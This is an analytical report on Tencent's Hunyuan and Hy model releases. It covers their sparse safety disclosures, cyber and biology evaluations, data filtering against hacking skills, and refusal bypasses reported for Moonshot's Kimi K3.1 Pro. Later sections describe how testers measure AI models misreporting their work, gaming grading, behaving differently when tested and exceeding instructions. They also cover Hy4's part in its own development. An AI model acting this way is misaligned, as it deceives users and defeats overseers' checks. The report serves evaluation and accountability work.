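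Tencent published the base model alongside the finished one, as it had with Hunyuan-Large and the four small models. A base model has not yet been trained to refuse requests, so anyone who downloads it has few or no refusals to remove, although turning it into a useful assistant takes some work. The lack of any test with safeguards removed is harder to excuse because Tencent already had versions without most of the safeguards and was running benchmarks on them.

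The finished Hy3 followed in July. Tencent's card describes problems that users of more than 50 products had found in the preview and the improvements made since:

| Internal measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented content (hallucination) | 12.5% | 5.4% |
| Errors of common sense | 25.4% | 12.7% |
| Problems in conversations of several turns | 17.4% | 7.9% |

Tencent also asked 270 experts to rate the model blind on tasks from their own work. Hy3 scored 2.67 out of 4, against 2.51 for GLM-5.1, a rival Chinese model. The company could run careful before-and-after comparisons and was willing to publish unflattering baseline results, but it published no such comparison for harmful requests. The card again has no safety section.

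The card does link to two retraining guides, one for ordinary retraining on examples and one for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the user decides what to reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. It can add skills as well as remove refusals.

By the time of Hy4 preview in August, Tencent was building training data with its own staff, including software engineers, finance analysts and security experts. Tencent does not say in the card what the security experts contributed, or whether their data covered attacks as well as defence. The card lists improvements in software, office work, game development and scientific research, but not security, and it includes no measurement of the model's security skills.

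The card has no safety section, and Tencent adds to its short list of limitations that "we would rather ship early and hear what breaks". Releasing early is a reasonable way to find bugs in a coding assistant, but it is a poor way to find dangerous capabilities in a model that Tencent cannot recall.

Tencent had 163 of its own experts compare Hy4 preview with rival models on 203 engineering tasks. A small trial with its security experts would have been similar, but would have needed an isolated network and more time per task.

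No full technical report on Hy3 or Hy4 has been found, although one may exist. The Hy4 preview page links to two papers, but one is about a method for processing long texts with less computation and the other is about a DeepSeek model. Researchers seem to have lacked a report on Hy3 too. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a study of how language models handle rare knowledge, cites Tencent's press release as its source for Hy3. This is fairly common, as the same reference list cites company blog posts for several other Chinese models.

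The difference between a technical report and a model card matters for safety because what little Tencent disclosed in 2024 and 2025 was in its descriptions of training data, which a model card doesn't include. Tencent may have used the same safety categories and red team for Hy3, or better ones, but it disclosed less as its models became stronger.

### What each document contains

| Model | Risks Tencent names | Safety tests it mentions | Safety scores in the text |
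|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-Large (2024) | Toxicity, private data, "other harmful data" | General benchmarks, which the card describes as validating safety | None |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (2025) | Nearly 1,000 categories, none of them identified | Red-team attacks; judge models that rate harmlessness | None |
| Hunyuan-A13B (2025) | Unspecified "risks" | None | None |
| Hunyuan 0.5B to 7B (2025) | None | None | None |
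| Hy3 preview (2026) | None | None | None |
| Hy3 (2026) | None, apart from unreliable answers | None | None |
| Hy4 preview (2026) | None, apart from slow reasoning and excessive checking | None | None |

Tencent describes no safety test with the safeguards removed or after retraining, no risk threshold and no outside safety check for any of these models. None of the documents names cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception or loss of control as a risk to be tested.

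### Phrases and scores that are easy to misread

Several of these documents contain terms that a hurried reader could mistake for safety results. AlignBench is the most likely to mislead. In AI safety, "alignment" usually means making a model pursue the goals its developers intend, including avoiding harm. *Hunyuan-Large* says that AlignBench measures how accurately a model follows instructions and meets the user's expectations, which is narrower. The model scored 8.3 on it, ahead of DeepSeek-V2.5 at 8.0. *Hunyuan-TurboS* reports results for a group of "alignment tasks", which it says assess agreement with human preferences on general topics.

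A high score on such tests is good for most users, but it has no clear relation to safety, because some users have harmful intentions. A model that did whatever anyone asked could score very well on AlignBench if the test's questions were harmless.

The phrase "data security" is also ambiguous. The Hunyuan-Large team uses it when discussing training examples, and in ordinary English it would mean protecting data from theft or leaks. But the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so the team may have meant that the examples themselves were harmless. On either reading, the phrase describes how Tencent handled data, not a test in which someone gave the trained model questions or tasks and recorded what it did.

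The fall in Hy3's hallucination rate is real, but the rate, like the later figure for Hy4, does not measure deception. Suppose a model tells a user that it has checked all 40 files in a folder when it has opened only ten. This might count as a hallucination, but the rate would not distinguish it from a mistaken date. The model could also mislead the user without inventing anything, for example by reporting the ten files that passed and leaving out the rest. Tencent trained Hy3 to state when evidence is missing, which should make it more honest about the limits of its knowledge, though not necessarily about its own actions.

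"Adversarial" has two meanings in the 2025 reports. The TurboS red team's adversarial testing consisted of attacks. Elsewhere, the same team calls certain training prompts "ideal adversarial examples" because the model answered them inconsistently, and these could be ordinary mathematics problems. The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* also mentions "adversarial prompt filtering" in a passage about training the model to perform well across many subjects, so the phrase is not evidence of a jailbreak test.

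### Could Tencent have run tests without publishing them?

There is good reason to think that Tencent ran safety tests it did not publish. It operates a public chatbot in China, so it should have had to measure how often the underlying model produced forbidden content, but no such figure appears in any of the eight documents. The TurboS team mentions its red team in one sentence and gives no findings. Tencent also describes the limitations it lists for Hy4 preview as "among" the known issues, which suggests that the list is incomplete.

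The more often a company publishes the tests it runs, the more strongly a missing result suggests that it didn't run the test. Suppose a reader initially thinks it equally likely that Tencent did or did not test a model for cyberattack skills. If Tencent would mention such a test half the time, finding no mention lowers the probability that it ran one from 50 per cent to 33 per cent (0.25 / 0.75). If it would mention one only a tenth of the time, the probability falls only to 47 per cent (0.45 / 0.95).

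Before Hy4, Tencent's habits look closer to the second case. The evidence therefore supports saying that Tencent published no frontier-risk evaluation in these reports and cards, but not that it never tested these models for severe risks.

For someone deciding whether to use a model, though, the difference between an unpublished test and no test is smaller than it seems. The unpublished test may have been excellent, or it may have consisted of only a dozen questions. The model may also have done badly, which would give Tencent a reason not to publish the results. A hospital or a regulator cannot rely on the test in any of these cases. The sensible course is to treat the model as untested for their purpose and ask Tencent for the results.

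Silence also puts Tencent at a disadvantage. If it tested Hy3 for cyberattack skills and found little, publishing the result would have given outsiders a baseline for judging Hy4.

### Were the models too weak to need testing?

A defender of Tencent could argue that these models were too weak to need a frontier-risk evaluation, and that a company with limited staff should instead test the models that might be dangerous. The argument is sound in principle, but how well it applies here depends on what the models could do when Tencent released them.

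| Model | GPQA-Diamond | Coding benchmark | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-Large | 42.4 | HumanEval | 90.0 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 62.1 | LiveCodeBench | 43.0 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 71.2 | LiveCodeBench | 63.9 |
| Hunyuan-7B | 60.1 | LiveCodeBench | 57.0 |
| Hy3 preview | 87.2 | SWE-bench Verified | 74.4 |
| Hy3 | – | SWE-bench Verified | 78.0 |
| Hy4 preview | 92.3 | – | – |

In the coding columns, a 78 on SWE-bench Verified represents far more skill than a 90 on HumanEval, because HumanEval consists of short programming exercises, while SWE-bench Verified requires a model to fix real faults in existing software. GPQA-Diamond shows the trend better. Hunyuan-Large got 58 per cent of the questions wrong, and less than two years later Hy4 preview got 8 per cent wrong.

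The defence is fairly convincing for Hunyuan-Large. It scored 42.4, below the 51.1 that Tencent lists for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights were already public, so someone looking for help with a weapon would have gained little from Tencent's release. The defence is even stronger for the smallest 2025 model, which has half a billion parameters and scored 23.3, about the same as guessing among four options.

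But size alone is a poor guide. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 61.1, almost 19 points above Hunyuan-Large, which is about a hundred times bigger and came out eight months earlier. A developer that exempted small models from testing based on last year's results would have missed this.

A13B is harder to dismiss because it matched OpenAI's o1 model on LiveCodeBench and came within seven points of it on GPQA-Diamond, according to Tencent's own comparison. One could still argue that A13B added little to what anyone could already get, since DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 had similar science scores and were also available for download. But this argument works only if somebody tested those models and found them safe enough. If every developer could point to a rival's equally capable model, none would have to test its own. A13B was also much smaller than DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3, so it needed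 less hardware and put the same capability within reach of more people.

By 2026, the argument that better models are already available offers very little defence. Tencent advertised Hy3 as a rival to open models two to five times its size. It placed Hy4 preview "at the open-source frontier", so by its own account few downloadable models were as capable.

None of this proves that Hy3 or Hy4 preview was dangerous. GPQA-Diamond is a set of multiple-choice questions and does not test whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work. Fixing software faults draws on some of the same knowledge as exploiting them, but attacking a network also takes planning and persistence. GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong general model, failed every run on the British institute's hardest cyber range. The institute learned this by running the test, since general benchmarks would not have settled it. A developer therefore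 needs at least a quick test of dangerous capabilities to support a claim that its model is too weak to be dangerous.

Tencent's later conduct also counts against the defence. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reported that the company had restricted Hy4's cybersecurity training data to "defensive" content to make the model less useful for cyberattacks. That announcement came less than ten weeks after Tencent had released the weights of Hy4 preview with no published test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

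## Judging the Hy4 tests for cyberattack and biological risk

When Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November 2026, it made two claims that appear in none of its earlier reports or cards. It said its security specialists had tested the model and found no sign of a raised risk that people would use it to hack software or get around protections. It said they had also found that Hy4 could not make harmful biological experiments much easier. InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters story, reports both claims.

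Tencent promised to publish its evidence in a "comprehensive system card" on cyber and biological safety alongside the weights, according to BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026). It did so on 20 November. The judgements below rest on Tencent's launch statements and press reports, not on the card itself. The card's benchmarks, scores, comparison models and tool settings therefore remain unchecked, and any of them could strengthen or weaken Tencent's case.

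Tencent had done at least some of the testing before the launch, which is an improvement on the preview. It could also have published the card on 4 November, when Hy4 was available only as a service. Outside experts would then have had sixteen days to find faults in the tests while Tencent could still withhold the weights.

The smaller Hy4 flash became downloadable two days after its launch, according to TechNode, and two days before the flagship's card appeared. Tencent had promised "system cards", and the plural may mean a separate card for flash or may just be loose wording. Tencent said flash processed more than 50 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) on its first day, according to TechNode, so many people use it. It should also be cheaper to retrain than the flagship. Tests of the flagship would give a reasonable upper limit on flash's capabilities if flash were weaker at everything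 and trained on the same restricted data, but Tencent would have to confirm both.

### What Tencent left out of the training data

Tencent's main precaution against cyberattacks was to select Hy4's training data. According to Reuters, the company filtered out material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing. 凤凰网科技 reports that the team kept defensive data on repairing flaws and on writing proofs of concept, which are small programs or inputs that show a flaw is real, for example by making the faulty software crash.

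| Material | What a model can learn from it | Tencent's choice | Value to the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs of concept | Showing that a flaw is real | Kept | Attackers need the same first step |
| Flaw repair | Changing code so that the flaw disappears | Kept | A repair points to the flaw in copies that nobody has updated |
| Exploit development | Turning a flaw into access or control | Removed | Defenders use it to decide which flaws are urgent |
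| Reverse engineering | Working out what a program does without its source code | Removed | Defenders use it to analyse malware |
| Penetration testing | Breaking into a network to find its weak points | Removed | Companies pay for it as a service |

Every row has an entry in the last column, so Tencent could not have divided this material cleanly. Its choice is still sensible, because a company that wants help with its own code mostly needs the first two rows and can hire specialists for the others.

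Accounts of the measure differ in how much they claim. BigGo Finance reports that Tencent removed Hy4's hacking abilities. Reuters says more carefully that the filter was meant to limit them. In the Chinese account, the team was trying to avoid increasing the model's potential offensive ability, which is the most modest claim and the easiest to believe. Even if a developer leaves out attack manuals, it still has to test the model to learn what it can do.

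It is also unclear when in training the filter was applied. A model first learns from general text, where attack techniques are scattered through bug reports, forum threads and code. Later training uses far less material, which a developer can inspect much more closely. The Chinese account places the filter in Hy4's "training phase", which could mean either stage or both.

This matters because Hy4 has the same number of parameters as Hy4 preview, which came out only 68 days earlier. Tencent says it greatly expanded both stages of training for the finished model, but doesn't say whether it continued from the preview's parameters. If it did, Hy4 inherited whatever the preview had learned about attacks, and the filter only kept it from learning more. If Tencent trained Hy4 from scratch, the filter could have had a much greater effect.

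### Why missing data can outlast a refusal

A little retraining can restore access to knowledge that a refusal only hides, but it can't supply material that the model never learned. The attacker has to find that material, prepare it and train the model on it, which takes more work and computing power.

The best-known evidence is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They then attacked the models by retraining them on such text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of retraining, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

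That result strongly supports the principle and makes Tencent's approach more promising for open weights than another round of refusal training would have been. But it may not fully apply to Hy4, which is more than a hundred times larger than those models and may infer more from whatever the filter missed. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered the initial training text, which Tencent may not have done.

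The supply of training text also depends on the subject. Three hundred million tokens is roughly the length of two thousand books. Few people could collect that much good material on biological weapons, but someone who wanted to teach Hy4 the hacking knowledge it lacks would find plenty. Security professionals constantly publish exploits, courses and accounts of past attacks because defenders learn from them.

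They might not need to retrain it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. Hy4 accepts about a million tokens at once, enough for several long manuals, and it can search for information and operate a command line. A model may be able to follow a good description of a technique that was not in its training data.

### Where the line between defence and attack gives way

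Researchers disagree about whether a proof of concept counts as exploit generation. In *Data-Centric Benchmarking of Exploit Generation in LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term for drafting proof-of-concept exploits from information about a known flaw. By that definition, Tencent kept some of the material it says it removed.

*ExploitGym*, by Jingxuan He, Thorsten Holz, Dawn Song and others, draws the line later, counting a vulnerability as an attack only once it is exploited to do real damage, such as reading files without permission or running the attacker's own code. A proof of concept that only crashes a program doesn't meet this standard, so Tencent's distinction has a reasonable basis.

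Which view fits better depends on the flaw. If a shop's website shows a customer's order to anyone who types in the order number, demonstrating the flaw means opening a stranger's order, which is already the attack. But with an error in how a program handles memory, getting from the first crash to control of the machine can take an expert weeks. Tencent's filter should help most with flaws of the second type.

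Even there, much of the difficulty lies in general skills. *ExploitGym* attributes it to detailed reasoning about programs, adaptation while the software is running, and steady progress through long tasks. Tencent advertises Hy4 as better at coding and long tasks, and the company could not remove those skills without ruining the product. Progress in ordinary software work may therefore make up for some of the missing training.

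Filters also miss some of the material they are meant to remove. If the available text contained a million documents on attack techniques and the filter caught 99 per cent of them, 10,000 would remain. Testing would be needed to show whether that is enough to teach a model the skill. Tencent would need to report how it identified the material and how often the filter was wrong.

Retraining is also a concern, and Tencent provides guides for it. Chen and colleagues studied how such training affects exploit generation, so the concern is plausible. Retraining Hy4 itself is expensive. The model uses only 49 billion of its 770 billion parameters for each token, but anyone retraining it must keep all of them in memory. A well-funded group could afford this more easily than a lone criminal could. The cheaper flash version lowers the cost for both.

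A good way to check the filter is to compare Hy4 with Hy4 preview, which is the same size and also has public weights. If the filter worked, Hy4 should be clearly better than the preview at repairing flaws but little better at turning them into attacks. The comparison would be imperfect, because Hy4 also had more training and the team may have restricted the preview's data too. But if Hy4 were much better at exploiting flaws, that would be strong evidence that the filter had failed at its main purpose.

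### What the cyberattack test can support

Tencent has publicly said who tested Hy4 and what the testers concluded, but it has not disclosed the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools or the models used for comparison. Without these details, the phrase "no sign of a raised risk" is hard to interpret, because a risk can only be raised relative to a baseline. If the testers compared Hy4 with the preview, Tencent had published no cyberattack results for that baseline. If they compared it with other downloadable models, how reassuring the conclusion is depends on how safe those models are.

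The number of attempts matters most when a model fails every time. Suppose Hy4 failed all 20 attempts to break into a test system. A model with a true success rate of 14 per cent would also fail all 20 about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the testers could not rule out a rate that high. After 200 straight failures, they still could not rule out a rate of 1.5 per cent. Either rate may be enough for an attacker who can run the model many times at low cost.

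The tools a model is given can affect its score more than chance does. Tencent's own security researchers showed this on CyberGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent receives a description of a known flaw and the faulty code, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. Tencent Xuanwu Lab's *Tencent Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026), dated 2 July, presents a system that gives a language model skills such as finding root causes and using a debugger. The system solved 1,265 of 1,506 tasks (84.0 per cent) on the first attempt. Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, had reported 68.7 per cent for the same language model with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

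This gap is 15.3 percentage points, and with about 1,500 tasks, chance would rarely produce one larger than three. The better system left roughly half as many tasks unsolved while using the same model. If Tencent tested Hy4 in a plain chat window, or even in an ordinary coding tool, it may have underestimated what a skilled attacker could do with the same weights.

Tencent Xuanwu Lab highlights building proofs of concept as one of its system's skills. The system turns its evidence into an input, checks whether the program crashes and tries again. Hy4's defensive training data covers the same activity. The model and the lab's system may therefore work well together, which would help defenders but is also the combination a tester should worry about.

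So four months before the launch, Tencent had both the people and the software for a demanding test. It has not said publicly whether the security specialists who tested Hy4 used these resources. If they did, and Hy4 still showed little ability to attack, the conclusion would be much more convincing.

CyberGym alone would not be enough, though, because it does not test the skills that Tencent's filter is meant to limit. A high score would only show that Hy4 had learned the material Tencent gave it. The filter's effect should appear in harder tests, where the model has to gain control of a program or, as on the British institute's cyber ranges, of a whole network. Readers of the card should therefore look for results at more than one of these levels. A high score on CyberGym with low scores on the harder tests would fit Tencent's claims, while low scores at every level might only mean that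 the testers used weak tools.

### What the biology test can support

More is known about the biology test. Tencent tested how well Hy4 could design experiments when the task had no single right answer, and in-house experts then reviewed the records of its work step by step. According to 凤凰网科技, they found that Hy4 had a strong grasp of basic biology but a limited ability to turn it into workable plans. They did not find that Hy4 significantly lowered the barrier to biological or chemical harm. Tencent also said the model was clearly behind frontier models at designing such experiments.

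This approach is better than a multiple-choice exam. Someone who tries to cause harm with biology has to get many practical steps right, and an expert who reads a whole plan can notice a missing or impossible step that would not show up in an automatic score. The finding is plausible. Models commonly learn facts before they can apply them reliably, and Hy4 preview's 92.3 per cent on GPQA-Diamond had already suggested that the model was not limited by a lack of knowledge.

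However, Tencent has not said publicly how many experts took part, how many plans they read or what they counted as workable. It would help to know whether they also judged plans from other models without being told which model wrote each plan, because experts who know that a plan comes from the company's new flagship may unintentionally judge it differently.

The comparison with frontier models is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because a model can trail the leaders and still be dangerous if the leaders are capable enough. The same skills are also more worrying in Hy4 than in a closed model, since a downloaded copy comes without the company's filters and account checks.

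"No substantial help" is a claim about what people can do with the model. An audit of Hy4's plans supports it only indirectly, because a person can combine an incomplete plan with textbooks, published papers and advice from a colleague. A more direct test is a trial in which volunteers work on a harmless task that needs similar skills, some with the model and ordinary web search and others with web search alone. If the group with the model does no better, the developer has good evidence that its model adds little. Such trials are slow and expensive, but Tencent has shown that it can organise hundreds of experts.

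Tencent's stated reason for reassurance about Hy4 also covers only part of the risk, because it concerns laboratory plans. Around the time of the launch, Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba took part in drafting a safety report for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-run technology forum. According to BigGo Finance, the report warned that AI's growing skill at tasks such as pathogen design could create major public-health risks. Designing a pathogen is largely computer work, and a model could be good at it even if it is poor at laboratory plans.

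Hy4 is fairly good at some biological computing. It worked with Hyra 2.0, Tencent's research agent, to develop HyCell, a small model that represents the state of individual cells. On seven cell datasets that it had not trained on, HyCell roughly matched Stack, a leading model, despite having about a fourteenth as many parameters. This work looks scientifically useful and has no direct connection to pathogens, but it shows that "limited ability in biology" would be too broad a summary of Tencent's findings.

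All the training material that Tencent is reported to have removed concerns cybersecurity. For biology, the Chinese account describes only the audit, though some accounts, including Chang's, present the limits on training data as a protection against harmful biology as well. If the audit is the only measure, Hy4's safety in biology depends on a present weakness of the model, which ordinary progress could remove in the next version without anyone deciding to take the risk.

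Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI, seems to expect such progress. He told a science symposium that AI's cyber and biological capabilities "will reach a threshold where they can actually cause harm", and thought biology might be the more complicated to manage. Yao also said that the gap between Chinese and American models is not large, while Tencent wrote in its launch blog that Hy4 is considerably behind the best closed models on the company's hardest internal tests. Both claims can be true of different tasks. The smaller the gap is, the sooner the biology finding will need retesting.

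### The six questions

| Question | Cyberattack | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Did Tencent name the risk? | Yes | Yes |
| Did anyone test Hy4 for it? | Yes, according to Tencent | Yes, according to Tencent |
| Are the design and numbers in its public statements? | Neither | An outline of the design, but no numbers |
| Did the testers remove safeguards or retrain the model? | No mention | No mention |
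| Did Tencent set a risk threshold beforehand? | No mention | It refers to a high-risk threshold without defining it |
| Did outsiders check? | Tencent names only its own specialists | Tencent names only in-house experts |

The answers cover the launch statements and press reports. According to BigGo Finance, Tencent promised that the card would detail both evaluations, so the third row is the most likely to improve.

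The fourth row matters most for a model with open weights. Hy4's main safeguard against hacking is that certain data was left out of its training, so the equivalent of switching the safeguard off is to put the data back. Tencent is unusually well placed to do this because it had to identify the data to remove it. It could train a private copy of Hy4 on the removed data and compare that copy's test results with the released model's. A large difference would show that the filter had a real effect and how much an attacker could gain by undoing it.

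Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with open weights in August 2025, its researchers retrained the larger one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. They found that it still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both areas. OpenAI published the method, so a Chinese developer could adopt it.

According to BigGo Finance, Tencent says Hy4 is far below the high-risk level in biology because it cannot yet turn basic knowledge into workable protocols. That is a reason for optimism, but outsiders cannot tell from it where the level is. Tencent might define the level as the point at which people with undergraduate training, helped by the model, complete a harmless stand-in task at a stated rate. It could then show how close Hy4 came, and others could judge whether the threshold was sensible.

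Tencent did use outside evaluators for another part of the launch, recruiting 213 professionals, 153 of them from other institutions, to rate models blind on 579 financial tasks. Hy4 scored 3.04, the highest among open models and just ahead of a DeepSeek model at 2.97. The biology audit mattered far more than a ranking of financial assistants, and a handful of outside biologists would have made its conclusion much easier to trust.

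Tencent presented the card as covering cyber and biological safety. Neither its launch statements nor the press reports mention a test for deception or loss of control. They say that Hy4 is entering a new stage of "recursive self-improvement", in which a model helps to develop other models, and that Hy4 raised a smaller model's training speed by 20.1 per cent.

### How other people have reacted

Few experts have commented publicly on the Hy4 tests themselves. Most of the people quoted around the launch were speaking about AI risk in general. Li Chijiang, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, had warned the United Nations in October that combining AI with biology and chemistry was making terrorist attacks easier to attempt. This suggests that Tencent's choice of risks matches official concern in China as well as concern abroad.

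Taiyo Fujii, a science-fiction author on the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, is more sceptical and compares predictions of AI doom to those of Nostradamus. Fujii worries more that nobody will take responsibility when something goes wrong, and thinks nobody is monitoring the companies. That concern applies to Hy4 whatever one thinks of the larger threat, because Tencent chose the tests, ran them and decided that the results were good enough.

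Yao defends the release of weights by arguing that openness can also strengthen defences. The argument has some merit, since a hospital can run Hy4 on its own machines to look for flaws in its own software. The filter makes the argument more persuasive because it is meant to benefit defenders more than attackers. A published comparison of flaw repair and exploitation would show how large that advantage is.

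### Moonshot's account of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, took this route before Tencent. It announced in October that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the model's weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The model is several times larger than Hy4. The launch post on Kimi's blog is mostly about coding, 3D modelling and financial research, but it has a section on the curbs. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls this section a frank account of how the company measured and then reduced the model's ability to write working exploits.

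Tencent's evaluation is broader because it includes biology, whereas the curbs Moonshot announced concern hacking. Moonshot seems to have been more informative about the one risk it addressed. It described measuring the skill it wanted to reduce, while Tencent's launch statements describe the restricted data and the verdict but not the measurement behind that verdict. Moonshot also published its account while the weights were still private, with a promise to release them by 4 November. Tencent would have done well to publish its account before releasing its weights too.

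Moonshot's case also shows why the stage of training matters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that cutting hacking data was part of the company's approach. But Maier infers that K3.1 Pro shares its base with the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the cuts began after the base had learned whatever it knew about attacks. The same doubt applies to Hy4 and its preview.

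In an outside test soon afterwards, Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3 per cent of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4 per cent after a simple manipulation (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). When refusals are this easy to bypass, the remaining protection is the model's inability to carry out the request, which for Hy4 depends on how well Tencent's filter worked.

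## Looking for tests of deception and loss of control, and for outside tests

A model that is poor at hacking and laboratory work can still mislead its users or do things nobody asked for. Tencent does not appear to have published a test of any Hunyuan model for deception or loss of control, unless Hy4's safety evaluation card includes one. Checking the card for the measurements described below would give a firm answer.

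Reuters presented Tencent's limits on hacking data as part of a wider effort by Chinese and American companies to prevent loss of control. A model that cannot hack will do less damage if it oversteps, but the limits do not make it less likely to overstep.

### What testers count

"Deception" and "loss of control" sound too vague to measure, but testers can break them down into behaviours that they can count.

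| Behaviour | Set-up | What the tester counts |
|---|---|---|
| Misreporting its own work | A task with one step that cannot succeed, and a full log | Final reports that contradict the log |
| Gaming its grading | A programming task with visible checks that are easy to cheat and hidden ones that are not | Programs that pass only the visible checks, and attempts to edit the checks |
| Behaving differently under test | The same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once disguised as ordinary work | The difference in misconduct between the two |
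| Acting beyond its instructions | A job with a stated limit and a tempting shortcut that breaks it | Runs in which the model takes the shortcut |
| Automating AI research | A research problem with a fixed budget of time and computing power | Progress compared with what skilled people achieve on the same budget |

A tester checking for misreporting also has to separate lies from honest errors. MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, first uses a neutral question to find out what the model treats as true. It then gives the model a reason to say something else, such as a role as a company's spokesman, and checks whether the two answers conflict. A model that is simply wrong gives the same wrong answer both times, so it does not count as dishonest.

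Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, used MASK in its monitoring of leading models in the third quarter of 2025. A higher score means a more honest model. Its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that only four models scored above 80, while 30 per cent of models scored below 50. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or what it has done. This is reasonable, but MASK tests honesty in conversation under pressure, which is quite different from a long task on a computer, and a model could do well at one and badly at the other.

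If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, all its other results look too good. Testers need many runs to detect this. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2 per cent of the runs that look like tests and in 10 per cent of those that look like real work. With 20 runs of each kind, a tester would expect about zero violations in the first group and two in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 300 of each, the expected counts are six and 30, and a gap that large would hardly ever occur by chance.

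### Hy4's honesty about failed proofs

The closest Tencent has come to measuring misreporting is a mathematics test it announced on 4 December 2026, in which Hy4 solved 52 of 140 open problems. 凤凰网科技 reports that 9.5 per cent of Hy4's claimed solutions were wrong, against 14.6 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 19.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Hy4 failed, it flagged the proof as incomplete without being prompted 95.7 per cent of the time.

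Together with Hy4's pass rate of 26.4 per cent, these figures suggest that it presented an unfinished or faulty proof as complete in roughly three of every 100 attempts, which is a good result for problems this hard. In 100 attempts, it would fail about 74 times and not admit the failure in about three of them (73.6 × 0.043 ≈ 3.2). The error rate among its claimed solutions gives nearly the same number (26.4 × 0.095 / 0.905 ≈ 2.8).

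The comparison with other models is harder to interpret, because the share of claims that are false depends on how many problems a model solves. If two models each make three false claims in 100 attempts, but one solves 26 problems and the other 59, the shares are about 10 and 5 per cent. The second model looks twice as honest only because it is better at mathematics. It would be fairer to compare the share of failed attempts that each model reports as failures.

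A false claim is not necessarily deceptive either, since mathematicians also publish proofs with gaps they have not noticed. Tencent published Hy4's raw reasoning on the 52 solved problems, which makes this easier to investigate. If the reasoning mentions a gap in a proof that Hy4 then presents as complete, that is much closer to deception than to error. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer, but it is far better evidence than the answer alone.

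Some of the published reasoning comes from failed attempts. Hy4 made eight attempts at Hammer's problem, a 65-year-old question about reconstructing convex shapes from X-ray data. Seven ended in acknowledged failure, and one succeeded by constructing two different shapes that give identical data from two X-ray sources. Tencent would do well to publish the reasoning on the other 88 problems too, which would be more useful for studying deception because Hy4 never solved them and any claim to have done so was false.

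An outside test of Hy4 gave a much less flattering result. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that when Hy4 did not know the answer to a factual question, it answered anyway 89 per cent of the time, according to DoNews's *腾讯混元Hy4去同福客栈打工，干得怎么样？* (2026). Hy4's candour about mathematics therefore does not extend to everything else. The two results are compatible because a model can find the gap in a proof by checking each line, but a half-remembered date has no steps to check.

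Neither test covers what Hy4 reports after carrying out a multi-step task with software tools. This matters more now that the model can operate a computer. A user who asks it to update 200 customer records will probably read its closing summary and not the log. Tencent reports that errors from unsupported assumptions fell from 23.1 per cent in the preview to 5.6 per cent in Hy4, but this figure, like the hallucination rate, measures accuracy rather than deception.

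Tencent already has most of what it needs for such a test. DoNews reports that the company trained Hy4 to use computers by having it practise repeatedly in a sandbox with several hundred applications. Tencent could add an explicit restriction to some of those tasks, such as a rule against opening a certain folder, and count how often Hy4 ignores it. It could also make some tasks impossible and compare the model's reports with the logs.

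Tencent's 2025 reports describe countermeasures to stop Hunyuan models from gaming their grading, but there is no published figure for how often this happens. Tencent's researchers do not appear to have published a paper testing a Hunyuan model for any of the five behaviours in the table. They study language models in other ways, as Tencent Xuanwu Lab did with CyberGym, but that work did not evaluate a Hunyuan release.

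### Hy4 preview's part in its own development

Tencent said in August that Hy4 preview had contributed to its own development by helping to optimise training methods, data strategies, evaluation frameworks and low-level operators (the small routines that do a model's arithmetic). The model proposed approaches, ran experiments and revised its ideas based on the results. The code, logs and feedback then went into the next round. Tencent called this an "early-stage recursive self-improvement loop".

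Skill at AI research is an unusual dangerous capability because the risk it poses is indirect. A model that has it can shorten the time between one generation of models and the next, and it can take over work that would otherwise help people understand what they are building.

Tencent has published two measurements of the models' contribution:

| Model | Work | Reported gain in throughput | What that means |
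|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 preview | Optimising the system that runs it | 31.8% | About 24% less computing time for the same output |
| Hy4, with the research agent Hyra 2.0 | Optimising the training of smaller models with the same design | 20.1% | About 17% less time for the same training run |

A human engineer would be pleased with either of these gains. 凤凰网科技 reports that Hy4 and Hyra 2.0 also automatically trained a model that beat the official version of one called Jev on several benchmarks. But these results don't amount to a test of how far Hy4 can automate AI research. Tencent doesn't say how well its engineers had tuned the original systems, how many attempts failed or how much people helped. It could find out much more by giving a few of its engineers the same starting code and budget.

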